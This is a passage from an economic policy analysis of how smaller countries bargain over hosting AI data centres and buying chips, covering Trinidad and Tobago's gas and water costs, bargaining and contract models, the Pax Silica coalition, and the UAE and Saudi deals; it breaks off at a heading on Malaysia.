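Trinidad and Tobago is a useful test because its economy already depends on gas. On 10 July 2026 its government signed three memoranda with American companies, two of them for data centres. According to TTT's *Government Signs Three MOUs For Potential US$5 Billion Investment*, the accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young intends to develop a 300 MW data centre with partners, and Hummingbird AI Holdings proposes a 150 MW one. Hummingbird's would open in early 2028 if the project goes ahead, and might later grow to 500 MW.

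Trinidad and Tobago's government expected more than 5,000 jobs from all three projects, including the steel project (Gibbs, 2026, *Trinidad and Tobago signs deals with U.S. companies for data centers*). Later accounts, including GZERO Media's, attributed all of these jobs to the data centres. Judging by Virginia, permanent jobs in the two data centres would be a small part of the total. If a building with 50 workers draws about 45 MW, 450 MW would mean ten buildings and 500 workers, or fewer if each building draws more power, as AI data centres do.

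The investment figure also seems low for equipped AI data centres. The government put the three projects together at more than $5 billion, but 450 MW would cost about $18 billion at $40 billion per gigawatt. The announced sum probably leaves out the chips, in which case the projects would provide buildings for computers that someone else owns.

The most serious objection to the two data centres proposed in Trinidad and Tobago came from Dax Driver, a former head of the country's Energy Chamber. In the Trinidad Guardian's *Driver questions power supply for proposed data centres* (2026), he calculated that they would use over 10,000 MWh a day, adding 40 to 45% to national electricity consumption. Nearly all of the country's electricity comes from gas, which is in short supply. The fertiliser company Nutrien had shut a large ammonia complex, and Methanex had shut one of its two methanol plants,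 because they could not agree on affordable gas supplies.

Driver estimated that the state gas company charges the power utility $1.90 per million British thermal units (mmbtu, the usual measure for gas), while petrochemical plants pay more than $6. These prices allow a rough estimate of what the country would give up. If generating 1 MWh takes 8 mmbtu, the data centres would need about 86,000 mmbtu a day. Selling it at $1.90 instead of $6 would cost the country

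86,400 × $4.10 × 365 ≈ $129 million a year,

or roughly $260,000 for each of the 500 jobs. The loss would be smaller if the closed plants would come back only at a lower price. It would also be avoidable, since nothing in the announced terms fixes the price of gas. Charging the full $6 would add about $33 per MWh to the cost of electricity, and an operator in a hurry could afford that.

The economist Roger Hosein, by contrast, welcomed the plans as a possible boost to the economy, but warned that they were at the earliest stage (*Hosein backs AI data centre MOU but says it's 'very early days'*, Trinidad Guardian, 2026).

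People worry more about water than gas because the water supply is already unreliable. Gibbs reports that most homes have tanks because the taps may run only once a week, and that some communities have gone weeks without any supply. The public utilities minister, Barry Padarath, promised that the data centres would not affect other customers. The centres would be built in a special economic zone in Debe and draw first on man-made ponds, then on desalination plants if necessary, according to Trinidad Guardian's *Govt says AI data centres planned for Debe, water supply protected* (2026).

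If cooling takes 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common figure for sites that cool by evaporation, the two data centres would need about 19 million litres a day. That is roughly what 80,000 people use at 250 litres each. Desalinating that much water would take less than 1% of the data centres' electricity and, at around $1 per thousand litres, cost some $7 million a year. Desalination can therefore solve the water problem, provided that the operator pays for it and the plants open before the data centres do. The gas problem is harder, because gas burned to power the data centres is no longer available to chemical plants.

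Hummingbird's standing is uncertain too. Ramdeo, a Trinidad Guardian reporter, wrote that critics had pointed to its lack of a public website and small corporate footprint, and that some people online had called it a shell company. Hummingbird responded by releasing details of its leadership and international partners. Neighbours are also bidding for data centres. The previous November, Guyana had signed a memorandum with the American chip maker Cerebras for a 100 MW data centre next to its planned gas-fired power plant. The Guyana Chronicle's *Guyana, Cerebras forge historic AI partnership* reports that Ernst & Young helped to arrange that deal as well. The consultants can therefore compare the two governments' offers, which the governments probably can't do themselves.

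On 20 November, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no rate or date and admitted that he had not yet told his officials. Three days later the Commerce Department announced a deal with Qatar that provides chips for American data centres there, so he may not carry out the threat. It still made Trinidad's preliminary plan less certain. Andy Knight, a professor of international relations, said in *Trump's threat puts T&T data centre plans in doubt* (Trinidad Guardian, 2026) that the country should find out whether the companies will come before it gives away power and water. The memoranda aren't binding, so Trinidad hasn't given anything away yet and can still set a gas price.

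### What the comparison with oil companies adds

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* examines who controls the terms of hosting, rather than whether hosting harms growth. It compares companies that now sell "sovereign AI" with the American and British oil companies in the Middle East before nationalisation. Aramco hired historians and political scientists to present its business as an "Arabian-American Partnership" that would modernise Saudi Arabia. This story also helped the king because it supported his claims to territory. Nvidia likewise describes its sales to governments as partnerships that bring national leadership in AI, a claim ministers can repeat to voters.

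In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas, which turned a political quarrel into a matter of calculation and left the company in control of the oil. New contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal authority, but a government without the skills and access to inspect a company's operations could make little use of it.

A host that takes a share of a data centre's revenue faces the same problem if the operator rents the chips to its own parent company, because the two can choose the price between them. A 2% share of the income from 300,000 chips running all year is about $53 million at $1 per chip per hour and $105 million at $2. The contract therefore needs a market benchmark for the price and a right to audit the accounts.

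The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since AI isn't tied to one place as oil was. It takes no position on whether countries should join such projects. Much of its evidence on AI comes from company blogs and announcements, which give the sellers' description of these deals and little detail about the contracts. The analogy can help negotiators work out what to ask, but it is weak evidence that host countries will end up like Iran.

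### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) apply the resource curse to AI in a different way in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that an oil state may neglect its people because its income doesn't come from them, while other governments educate their citizens and keep them healthy partly because taxes come from citizens' work. In their view, if AI came to do most valuable work, governments and companies would earn their income from AI and lose that reason to invest in people. Citizens would also lose the power to strike or to take their skills elsewhere.

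Norway is the usual counterexample, and Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can prevent such a curse. It is less clear whether institutions that developed while rulers relied on workers would last if rulers no longer needed workers. The argument is also weak unless AI replaces most workers rather than making them more productive, which isn't certain.

A resource curse would require AI income to make up a large part of the government's revenue, and ordinary hosting brings in far too little. Kuwait and Qatar receive tens of thousands of dollars per citizen from oil and gas, whereas $650 million a year from hosting would be about $430 per person even in Trinidad and Tobago, which has 1.5 million people. A small Gulf state with several gigawatts of data centres and shares in the companies that use them could get much closer, but it already depends on resource rents, so AI would prolong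 that dependence.

Most late-adopting states face nearly the opposite danger, a shrinking tax base. If a government raises $10 billion a year from taxes on wages and imported AI services replace a fifth of the taxed work, it loses $2 billion a year, while the profits go to companies in California. A data centre paying $200 million a year in tax would make up a tenth of the loss. The government would still depend on its taxpayers as much as before, but they would have less income to tax.

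Owning shares in AI companies, as Forethought suggests, would give a country some of their profits and some risk of the resource curse. Norway handles the same risk with a rule that limits what the government spends from its oil fund to the fund's expected return, about 3% a year. The rest of the budget still has to come mostly from taxes.

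## In theory, when does it pay to wait?

Trinidad and Tobago has signed nothing binding, so its government can still accept the terms on offer, bargain over them or wait for something better. Economists' models of this choice don't give a date for signing, but they show what the decision depends on, and the answer differs for model access, chips, electricity and political promises.

### Patience

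The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining in 1982. Two parties can share $100 million, but only once they agree how to split it. One proposes a split. The other accepts it, or refuses and proposes a different split in the next round, and this can go on forever. Both lose something with each round of delay, because money is worth less the later it comes.

Suppose a month passes between offers, and each month of delay costs a country 1% of the value of its share and a company 3%. Let *x* be the fraction the country keeps when it makes the proposal, and *y* the fraction the company keeps when it does. Whoever proposes must offer the other side just what that side could get by refusing and proposing a month later, so

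1 − x = 0.97y and 1 − y = 0.99x.

The solution is x ≈ 0.756, so the country gets about $76 million. If the company proposes first, the country still gets about $75 million. But if the country were the one losing 3% a month, it would get only about $25 million.

In the model, the two sides settle in the first round because both can predict what would follow a refusal. The country does well because it could tolerate a delay, but an actual delay would only waste part of the $100 million. Real talks drag on partly because neither side knows how patient the other is, so a government may turn down a first offer to show that it isn't desperate.

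Operators are usually impatient, since a year's delay on a 1 GW campus costs the owner billions. The US government is in a hurry too. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the American export programme as an attempt to use a temporary opportunity to win countries over before China does. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica at the State Department, spoke of a race for market share to make American-led systems the global default, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. But a minister who faces an election next year may be more impatient than either the operators or the US government.

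Patience helps the host less if the company has a good enough alternative. If the company could make $60 million by building in another country, it will refuse the $24 million above, and the host can keep at most $40 million however long it is willing to wait. An alternative worth $20 million would make no difference, because the company already gets more than that.

The model also assumes that both sides always resume negotiating after a refusal. IFP notes that US officials spent a year of intensive high-level work on the agreements with the United Arab Emirates and cannot do the same for dozens of countries. A small country that refuses an offer may therefore not get another, because the officials have moved on to other countries.

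### Keeping the choice open

A country can also gain by waiting when it doesn't yet know what a deal is worth. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) sets out the reasoning. Suppose a country must spend $1 billion on power lines and tax relief to host a campus, and can never get that money back. In a year it will know whether demand is strong, which would make the campus worth $1.8 billion to the country, or weak, which would make it worth $400 million. Both are equally likely.

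If the country signs today, it gets something worth $1.1 billion on average for $1 billion, a gain of $100 million. If it waits, it can see whether demand is strong and sign only if it is. That gives it a 50% chance of gaining $800 million, which is worth about $364 million today at a discount rate of 10%. Waiting is better by about $264 million, even though signing today would be profitable on average.

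Nearly all of this advantage, which economists call *option value*, comes from avoiding the bad case. If strong demand made the campus worth $2.5 billion instead of $1.8 billion, waiting would still be better by about $232 million. Signing today is still better if the first year of hosting is worth more than $264 million to the country, or if the chance that the company will go elsewhere while the country waits is above about 70%.

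The operator can also wait, and its option to do so is usually worth more than the host country's. A typical 1 GW data centre costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so an operator that builds too early has almost no way to save money afterwards. This helps explain why operators ask for offtake guarantees, which let them build without waiting because the host has agreed to pay even if demand is low.

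Waiting has little option value when a deal is easy to leave, so a government can sign it now. IFP recommends that the American programme favour cloud services partly because providers can serve a country from abroad until local demand is clear. But it also sees an advantage in subscriptions tying commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". As that dependence grows, a contract that a ministry could drop in its first year may be very hard to drop by its fifth.

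### When one country's signature hurts the others

Rubinstein's model has one country facing one company. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) studies one party, the "principal", that makes offers to many others when each deal affects the rest. Each of them will accept an offer that beats their fallback, which is what they would get by refusing while everyone else accepts. The principal's profit is therefore the total gain from the deals minus the sum of these fallbacks.

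If signing hurts those who stay out, each deal lets the principal offer less to the remaining parties, and it tends to sign up more parties than is good for the group as a whole. If signing helps those who stay out, it tends to sign up too few. Segal proves this for cases where the total gain depends only on the total amount traded, and gives a counterexample where the gain depends on more than that.

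In a simple example, three countries, A, B and C, each have an outside option worth 10, which falls by 4 for every other country that signs, perhaps because the signers get the scarce chips. The supplier gains 12 from each signature and makes one final offer to each country in turn, starting with A. We can solve this by working backwards from the last decision.

- **C** has 10 − 8 = 2 if it stays out after A and B have signed, so it accepts an offer of about 2. If only one of them has signed, C accepts about 6, and if neither has, about 10. A signature is worth 12 to the supplier, so the supplier always makes an offer that C accepts.
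- **B** knows that C will sign. If A has signed, staying out leaves B with 2, and if A has refused, with 6. The supplier can afford either, so B always signs.
- **A** knows that B and C will sign whatever it does. Refusing leaves it with 2, so it accepts about 2.

Each country had 10 and ends up with about 2, although none of them made a mistake. The supplier pays 6 in total for signatures worth 36.

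The deals can go through even when they destroy value. Suppose a signature is worth only 9 to the supplier, less than the 10 each country starts with. If A refuses, the supplier can pay B the full 10 and lose 1, because C will then accept 6, which gives the supplier a profit of 3. A therefore expects both of the others to sign, and again accepts 2. All three sign, and the countries and the supplier together end up with 27 instead of 30.

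In *Contracts and externalities* (2006), Genicot and Ray find a similar mix of good and bad offers in a more general model, where each party's outside option improves with the number of others who are still free, and the parties never fail to coordinate by accident. The principal first makes good offers to several parties at once, then approaches the rest one at a time with offers close to the lowest outside option.

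Assuming that each country gets only one final offer is harsh, since a real supplier can come back next year. Genicot and Ray also solve the model with repeated offers. The countries can sometimes force a delay, but they eventually have to sign. Even when they are almost perfectly patient, they end up clearly worse off than if none of them had signed.

### A pact, or a second supplier

Now suppose that A, B and C make a binding pact to sign together or not at all. The supplier can no longer lower one country's outside option by signing up its neighbours, so it has to pay each of them at least 10. Since a signature is worth 12, that leaves a gain of 2 per country to bargain over, and who gets it depends on how patient each side is. In the table, the supplier keeps that gain.

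| Arrangement | Each country in the pact gets | Each country outside it gets | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | – | 2 | 30 |
| Pact of two | 6 | 2 | 22 |
| Pact of all three | 10 | – | 6 |

A pact between two countries already helps them, because the supplier can then pressure them only with a deal signed by a country outside the pact. Neighbours therefore don't need to wait for the whole region to agree before forming one.

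The supplier has a strong reason to break the pact. If A leaves and signs alone while B and C stay together, the supplier can pay A up to 18 and still make as much as it would from the pact of three. If the whole pact collapses when A leaves, the supplier can pay A up to 26. The pact therefore holds only if a country that leaves forfeits a deposit of at least 8. If one departure would end the pact, the deposit must be at least 16, which is more than the whole outside option was worth.

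A second supplier gives a country similar protection without the need for partners. Suppose a Chinese company, or an open-weight model on the country's own servers, is worth 8 to each country no matter who else signs. Then no country accepts less than 8, which is nearly as good as the pact of three and far better than 2. A country that promises to keep the second supplier out gives up that gain.

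### When waiting for the others pays

Signatures can also help the countries that stay out. Suppose good sites with power become scarcer as countries sign, so each signature raises every other country's outside option by 4. The outside option of a country that stays out is then worth 14 after one other signature and 18 after two. The supplier still gains 12 from each signature.

If A or B has signed, C wants at least 14, which is more than its signature is worth, so C stays out. If neither has signed, C accepts 10. B knows this, so it can refuse and get 14 when C signs, and A can do the same. So A and B wait and get 14, while C, which has nobody left to wait for, signs for 10.

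Each country would like the others to sign first, so too few deals happen. If two countries signed, the three countries and the supplier would get a total of 42, but only one signs, and the total is 40. Segal describes the same problem when a company tries to buy up all the plants in an industry. An owner who refuses to sell will profit from the higher prices that follow, so the takeover may fail even though it would raise the industry's total profit.

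Nobody has measured how much a deal in Malaysia helps or hurts Kenya, so the 4 in these examples is invented. Whether a deal helps or hurts other countries depends on what they are bargaining over. For chips, licences and the attention of American officials, one country's deal probably hurts the others, because these are limited. For sites with power, it may help them, as long as demand for sites grows faster than new ones open. Once several large campuses are running, the companies will need the next site less, and a country that waited too long will have lost its premium.

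Countries that have already signed can also lose from later deals. Suppose A and B both buy computing capacity to resell in their region, where the price of a unit is $120 minus $1 for every unit on sale. If each buys 30 units, the price is $60 and each earns $1,800, so A would pay up to $1,800 for its share. But once A has paid that, the supplier and B together do best if B buys 45 units. The price then falls to $45, and A earns only $1,350, a loss of $450.

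A government that pays for the status of "regional hub" should ask for a limit on how much the supplier sells to neighbouring countries, or a refund if the supplier exceeds that limit. Segal's analysis suggests that the supplier may also want such a clause, because a buyer who expects those sales will otherwise pay less from the start.

### Falling prices

The most popular argument for waiting is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 million a year from now.

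The rate varies a lot by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis that found yearly falls of 3.2-fold on one set of competition mathematics problems and 24.5-fold on another set of mathematics problems. It also cites a second analysis that found falls ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. At 3.2-fold, the $100 million would shrink to about $31 million in a year.

Whether the falling price is a reason to wait depends on how the government pays. If it pays the $100 million up front for something it will use for years, waiting a year saves about $92 million, so it should wait unless a year's use is worth more than that. A ministry that pays by use has no such reason, because it will pay next year's price for next year's use. It should buy whatever use is worth today's price.

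Fixing the price in advance is expensive if prices then fall. A government that signs for five years at $100 million a year pays $500 million. If it instead bought the same service each year at market prices that fell 13-fold a year, it would pay about $108 million. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) treats cheaper tokens, the units of text by which developers charge, as a problem for AI's investors. A seller who expects prices to fall has an incentive to offer a long contract at today's price.

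This fall in price applies to a fixed level of capability, but governments rarely want the same thing for five years. Total bills can rise even as unit prices fall. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A country that always wants the newest model will save much less, but one that is content with last year's may hardly have to pay for models at all. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

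Buildings, electricity and chips don't get 13 times cheaper in a year. Part of the fall in AI prices comes from better models, which also run on chips a country already owns, so a country that buys some chips now still benefits from that part. Chips are also scarce. In November 2026 Epoch AI still found that demand exceeded supply, so a country that waits for a better price may find that others have taken the chips.

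Power takes the longest to arrange. Large gas turbines already take years to arrive, and a utility that delays its order by a year gets its turbine at least a year later. Meanwhile, the premium that operators would pay for early power, at most about $650 million a year for 1 GW, goes to another country.

A government can therefore sign some parts of a deal now and hold back others:

| Item | What changes while the country waits | What the models suggest |
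|---|---|---|
| Model access paid by use | The price falls | Start now, on short contracts |
| Computing at a fixed price, or an offtake guarantee | The same service gets much cheaper | Wait, or tie the price to the market |
| Power stations and grid lines | The country loses its place in the queue | Start now if homes and factories could use the power |
| A site with power ready | The premium lasts until others catch up | Bargain now |
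| Chips for national use | Better chips appear, but supply stays tight and licences may get harder | Order a modest number early |
| A promise to exclude a rival supplier | The country keeps its second supplier | Hold back, and sell it only for something with a fixed date |

The advice on exclusion is the least certain. A promise of exclusion is hard to take back, which is a reason to wait, but it is worth most while Washington thinks it is in a race. If IFP is right that the window is temporary, the United States will offer less for the promise once the window closes. Making the promise for a few years at a time would avoid most of the problem, if the United States accepted that.

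These models also leave out what people lose while their government waits. If a country goes a year without a system that detects tuberculosis on X-rays, more people die, and a later discount doesn't undo those deaths. Ministries learn what they need by using AI, so a government that buys nothing may be no better informed in a year. A small purchase now can therefore make it more worthwhile to delay a large one.

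### Bargaining together

Most proposals for joint bargaining ask for much less than a pact in which either every country signs or none does. Leicht advises governments to assemble groups of buyers who know what capabilities they want. Developers might welcome this, since it saves them work too. A supplier short of diplomats would also rather negotiate once with ten small countries than separately with each.

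Neighbouring countries could also sell together. Just Security suggests regional agreements that treat the security of AI infrastructure and the expansion of clean power as joint aims, and notes that Singapore already imports hydropower from Laos through Thailand and Malaysia. Countries that share a grid could offer a gigawatt that none of them could supply alone, and agree on a minimum price for it.

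Shared computing centres, such as the European Union's planned gigafactories, give their members something to fall back on, like the second supplier in the example, but don't bargain with anyone. The Forum of Small States, a group at the United Nations that Singapore founded, has a digital branch that mainly shares advice. A group like that could start by comparing draft contracts, which would cost its members nothing and let each see what the same company had offered the others.

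Governments seem to want similar things. Organisers of an international dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Countries can agree on what to ask for more easily than they can refuse a good private offer. In the three-country example, the supplier can pay the first defector nearly twice what the pact is worth to that country. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, shows how a principal, here the supplier, can do this systematically. It ranks the parties and makes the first an offer worth accepting whatever the others do. It then makes the second an offer worth accepting once the first has signed, and so on down the list.

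Joint purchasing of vaccines ran into this problem in 2020. Rich countries backed COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world, while signing their own contracts with manufacturers, which put them ahead in the queue. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. AI chips resemble vaccines in 2021 because they are scarce and their makers' governments can stop exports.

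Members of a group also differ in wealth. Qatar can buy chips that Kenya can't afford, so there may be no deal that suits both. Contracts are often secret, so the others may learn that a member has signed alone only after it has happened. The minister who signs gets publicity, while the harm falls on neighbouring countries.

Large groups are weaker still. Segal shows that as the number of parties grows, each comes to act as if its own decision made no difference to the outcome. In principle the supplier could write a contract that makes every signature count, but even a small chance that some replies are lost would make it fail. A government in a group of fifty would reason the same way and sign.

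The most realistic pact therefore seems to be a small group of neighbours with a short list of minimum terms. They might agree to refuse offtake guarantees above a certain size, charge data centres at least the cost of their power, and publish the contracts. Members can check whether the others keep these terms, and a member gains less by breaking one than by leaving a full pact, so a modest deposit might be enough to deter it.

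### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States leads the largest groups so far. Eleven states joined the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). By the summer of 2026 it had grown to 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America. Several members are plainly late-adopting states. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the Philippines among them.

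Members of Pax Silica promise each other very little. The *Pax Silica Declaration* says only that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 governments signed in June, likewise expresses a "desire to pursue" a shared approach. The European Commission has confirmed that the Pax Silica declaration is political and not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Euronews. France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

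Bean, who supports Pax Silica, describes it as a hub and spokes, with a common declaration and a separate agreement between the United States and each partner. This lets Washington use what each partner is best at, but each member still bargains alone, as A, B and C did without a pact. The members coordinate against China, and the more of them keep Chinese suppliers out, the weaker everyone's second option becomes.

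The November 2026 accord goes a little further. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that nine governments had an agreement to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to set up five working groups, on subjects such as the use of AI in important industries and supply chain security. The declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations.

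Singapore's experience suggests that signing a buyers' pact brings a country little benefit. Four days after the signing, the new American chip rule took effect, and Singapore was among the five countries whose own companies need a licence for advanced chips. Officials may have settled the list long before, and Singapore might have faced worse treatment outside the group. Still, a member of such a pact would expect at least to be exempt from its partner's restrictions.

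The initiative also offers little money. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. (Bean gives the Panama request as $50 billion, which is probably a mistake.) The fund would cover less than 1% of the cost of a single 1 GW data centre. Bean found few tangible results by the summer and warned that the initiative will suffer if partners see no clear benefits.

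That warning gives the members some leverage if they act together. The United States needs Japanese equipment, South Korean memory chips, Indian customers and Gulf capital, and their governments will now meet regularly in the working groups. They could use those meetings to ask for notice before the next cut-off, or for an exemption from chip licences for every signatory. If one country asked alone, the United States could easily satisfy it with a private favour.

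## What have countries that signed early received?

Between 2023 and 2025, a few countries signed AI deals with American companies or welcomed them. At the time, the US government had no standard offer and no group of partner countries to join. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) made the largest deal. By late 2026 it had received more than most of these countries, but far less than the original announcement suggested.

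### The United Arab Emirates

On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the ten-square-mile campus and operate it with American partners, using nuclear, solar and gas power. American cloud companies could use it to serve everyone within 3,200 km, nearly half the world's population. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that costs $30 billion and involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

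Washington offered the UAE access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. The UAE also promised strict measures to stop anyone diverting the chips, and both governments agreed to tighten checks on customers. They reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, so the deal was mainly about where to put the data centres.

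Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. Qatar's agreement of November 2026 gives its national company up to a third of a much smaller total.

The framework was a political agreement, and the chips still needed export licences, which Washington had required for advanced chips going to the Gulf since 2023. The first licences under the framework came in autumn 2025 and covered American companies' data centres in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 itself, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, so 35,000 would use about 70 MW, or 1.4% of the campus's capacity. By approving chips in small batches, the United States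 kept leverage over the UAE that it would have lost with a single large licence.

The UAE has invested faster than it has received chips. In July 2026 an investor group that includes BlackRock and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, completed its purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, at an enterprise value (the price including debt) of $40 billion. Rahman (2026) reports in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* that the group then committed another $5 billion. MGX paid only part of this, and buying an existing company doesn't by itself add any data centres.

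Such investments by the UAE work a little like a deposit that keeps members of a pact from leaving. The assets are in a country whose government could freeze them, so the UAE would put them at risk if it went back to Chinese suppliers. They are not a fee for chips, since the UAE owns them and may well profit from them.

On 8 December 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the first two buildings on the campus, which will provide 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers before customers use them, is only now beginning. The plan was to have this capacity online in 2026, so it will probably be a few months late. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100 MW data centre in Ajman, another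 emirate.

The UAE can supply the first buildings without much trouble, but it would probably need a lot of new generating capacity for the remaining 4.8 GW. Zanon (2026) notes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

### The OpenAI agreements of November 2026

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who then watched the signing of four agreements. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes them:

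- Abu Dhabi's government is turning a set of its policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot with the food safety authority already covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision.
- Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign investor, will use AI with OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary, Inception42, to analyse investments and assess risks.
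- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE.
- A further agreement covers energy.

These are access deals, and they came eighteen months after the siting deal. The food-import pilot runs on chips inside the UAE through what OpenAI calls its local inference service. This keeps the government's data in the country but would not protect the service from an order like the one Washington sent Anthropic in June.

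The pilot is small next to a 5 GW campus, but it may matter more to ordinary Emiratis, because a data centre full of American tenants doesn't speed up anyone's permit.

It is hard to say whether the UAE won these agreements as an early partner or as a source of money. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, mentions reports that funds in the region were discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A company raising that much has good reason to sign agreements in Abu Dhabi, regardless of what happened in 2025.

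### The security risk to Gulf sites

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings's August paper on overseas data centres describes structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In September, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal.

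Stargate UAE could be attacked next. In April, Iran's armed forces named it as a potential target in a video that included a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

Data centres make good targets, according to Brookings, because they are difficult to hide and an attacker doesn't have to hit the chips. A large cluster stops working if it loses its transformers, generators or cooling. Operators can build underground, reinforce walls, jam drones or install air defences, but these measures are expensive and may not stop a long attack by swarms of cheap drones, or a strike on the power supply outside the fence. Brookings adds that a host government negotiating a deal cannot promise that nobody will bomb the site.

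The paper also covers peacetime dangers. Spies or insiders could steal a model's weights, sabotage equipment or gain hidden access to the systems. The host's courts and intelligence services could legally force a company to hand over data, and even close allies' laws don't always match American interests. Brookings treats these dangers as reasons to decide case by case which kinds of work belong in which country. The paper does not yet estimate how likely they are, since it is the first in a nine-month series.

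Brookings writes from the American side, and a host should read its list differently. Each American worry tends to become a condition on the host, such as inspections, limits on who may enter the building or a say in who the customers are. But Brookings warns that the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend clusters that it could not quickly replace. That is a drawback for Washington but may be one of the best things about the deal for a small Gulf state. However, Iran has attacked Gulf states during the war partly because they host Americans.

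Six people told Reuters that the UAE government was revising its plans for the campus, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Ideas under discussion include underground buildings, drone and missile interceptors, backup power, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first phase should go ahead with some changes. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

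If the UAE spreads the campus out, it may lose some bargaining power. Training a frontier model works best when the chips are close together, so a dispersed network would be better suited to inference, which can run at many smaller sites. American companies can replace inference capacity elsewhere more easily than training capacity. The UAE was the country most likely to gain the structural leverage that Brookings worries about, but the war has reduced its chances.

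### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia began in the same week as the UAE, in May 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, HUMAIN, and Nvidia agreed to supply it with an initial 18,000 GB300 chips and several hundred thousand over five years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s for HUMAIN, the same number as for G42, with similar security and reporting conditions. The Saudi government raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. As in the UAE, the investment pledge was a political commitment without the legal force of the licence.

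Construction has been slower. HUMAIN and a Saudi developer, DataVolt, have started work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). HUMAIN plans more than 6 GW across the country and says it is on schedule despite the war. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that the company wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At about $40 billion per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost $240 billion, so this round would cover about 1% of the plan. The 6 GW is still an ambition, though HUMAIN can borrow and raise more, and its tenants may bring their own chips.

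### Malaysia

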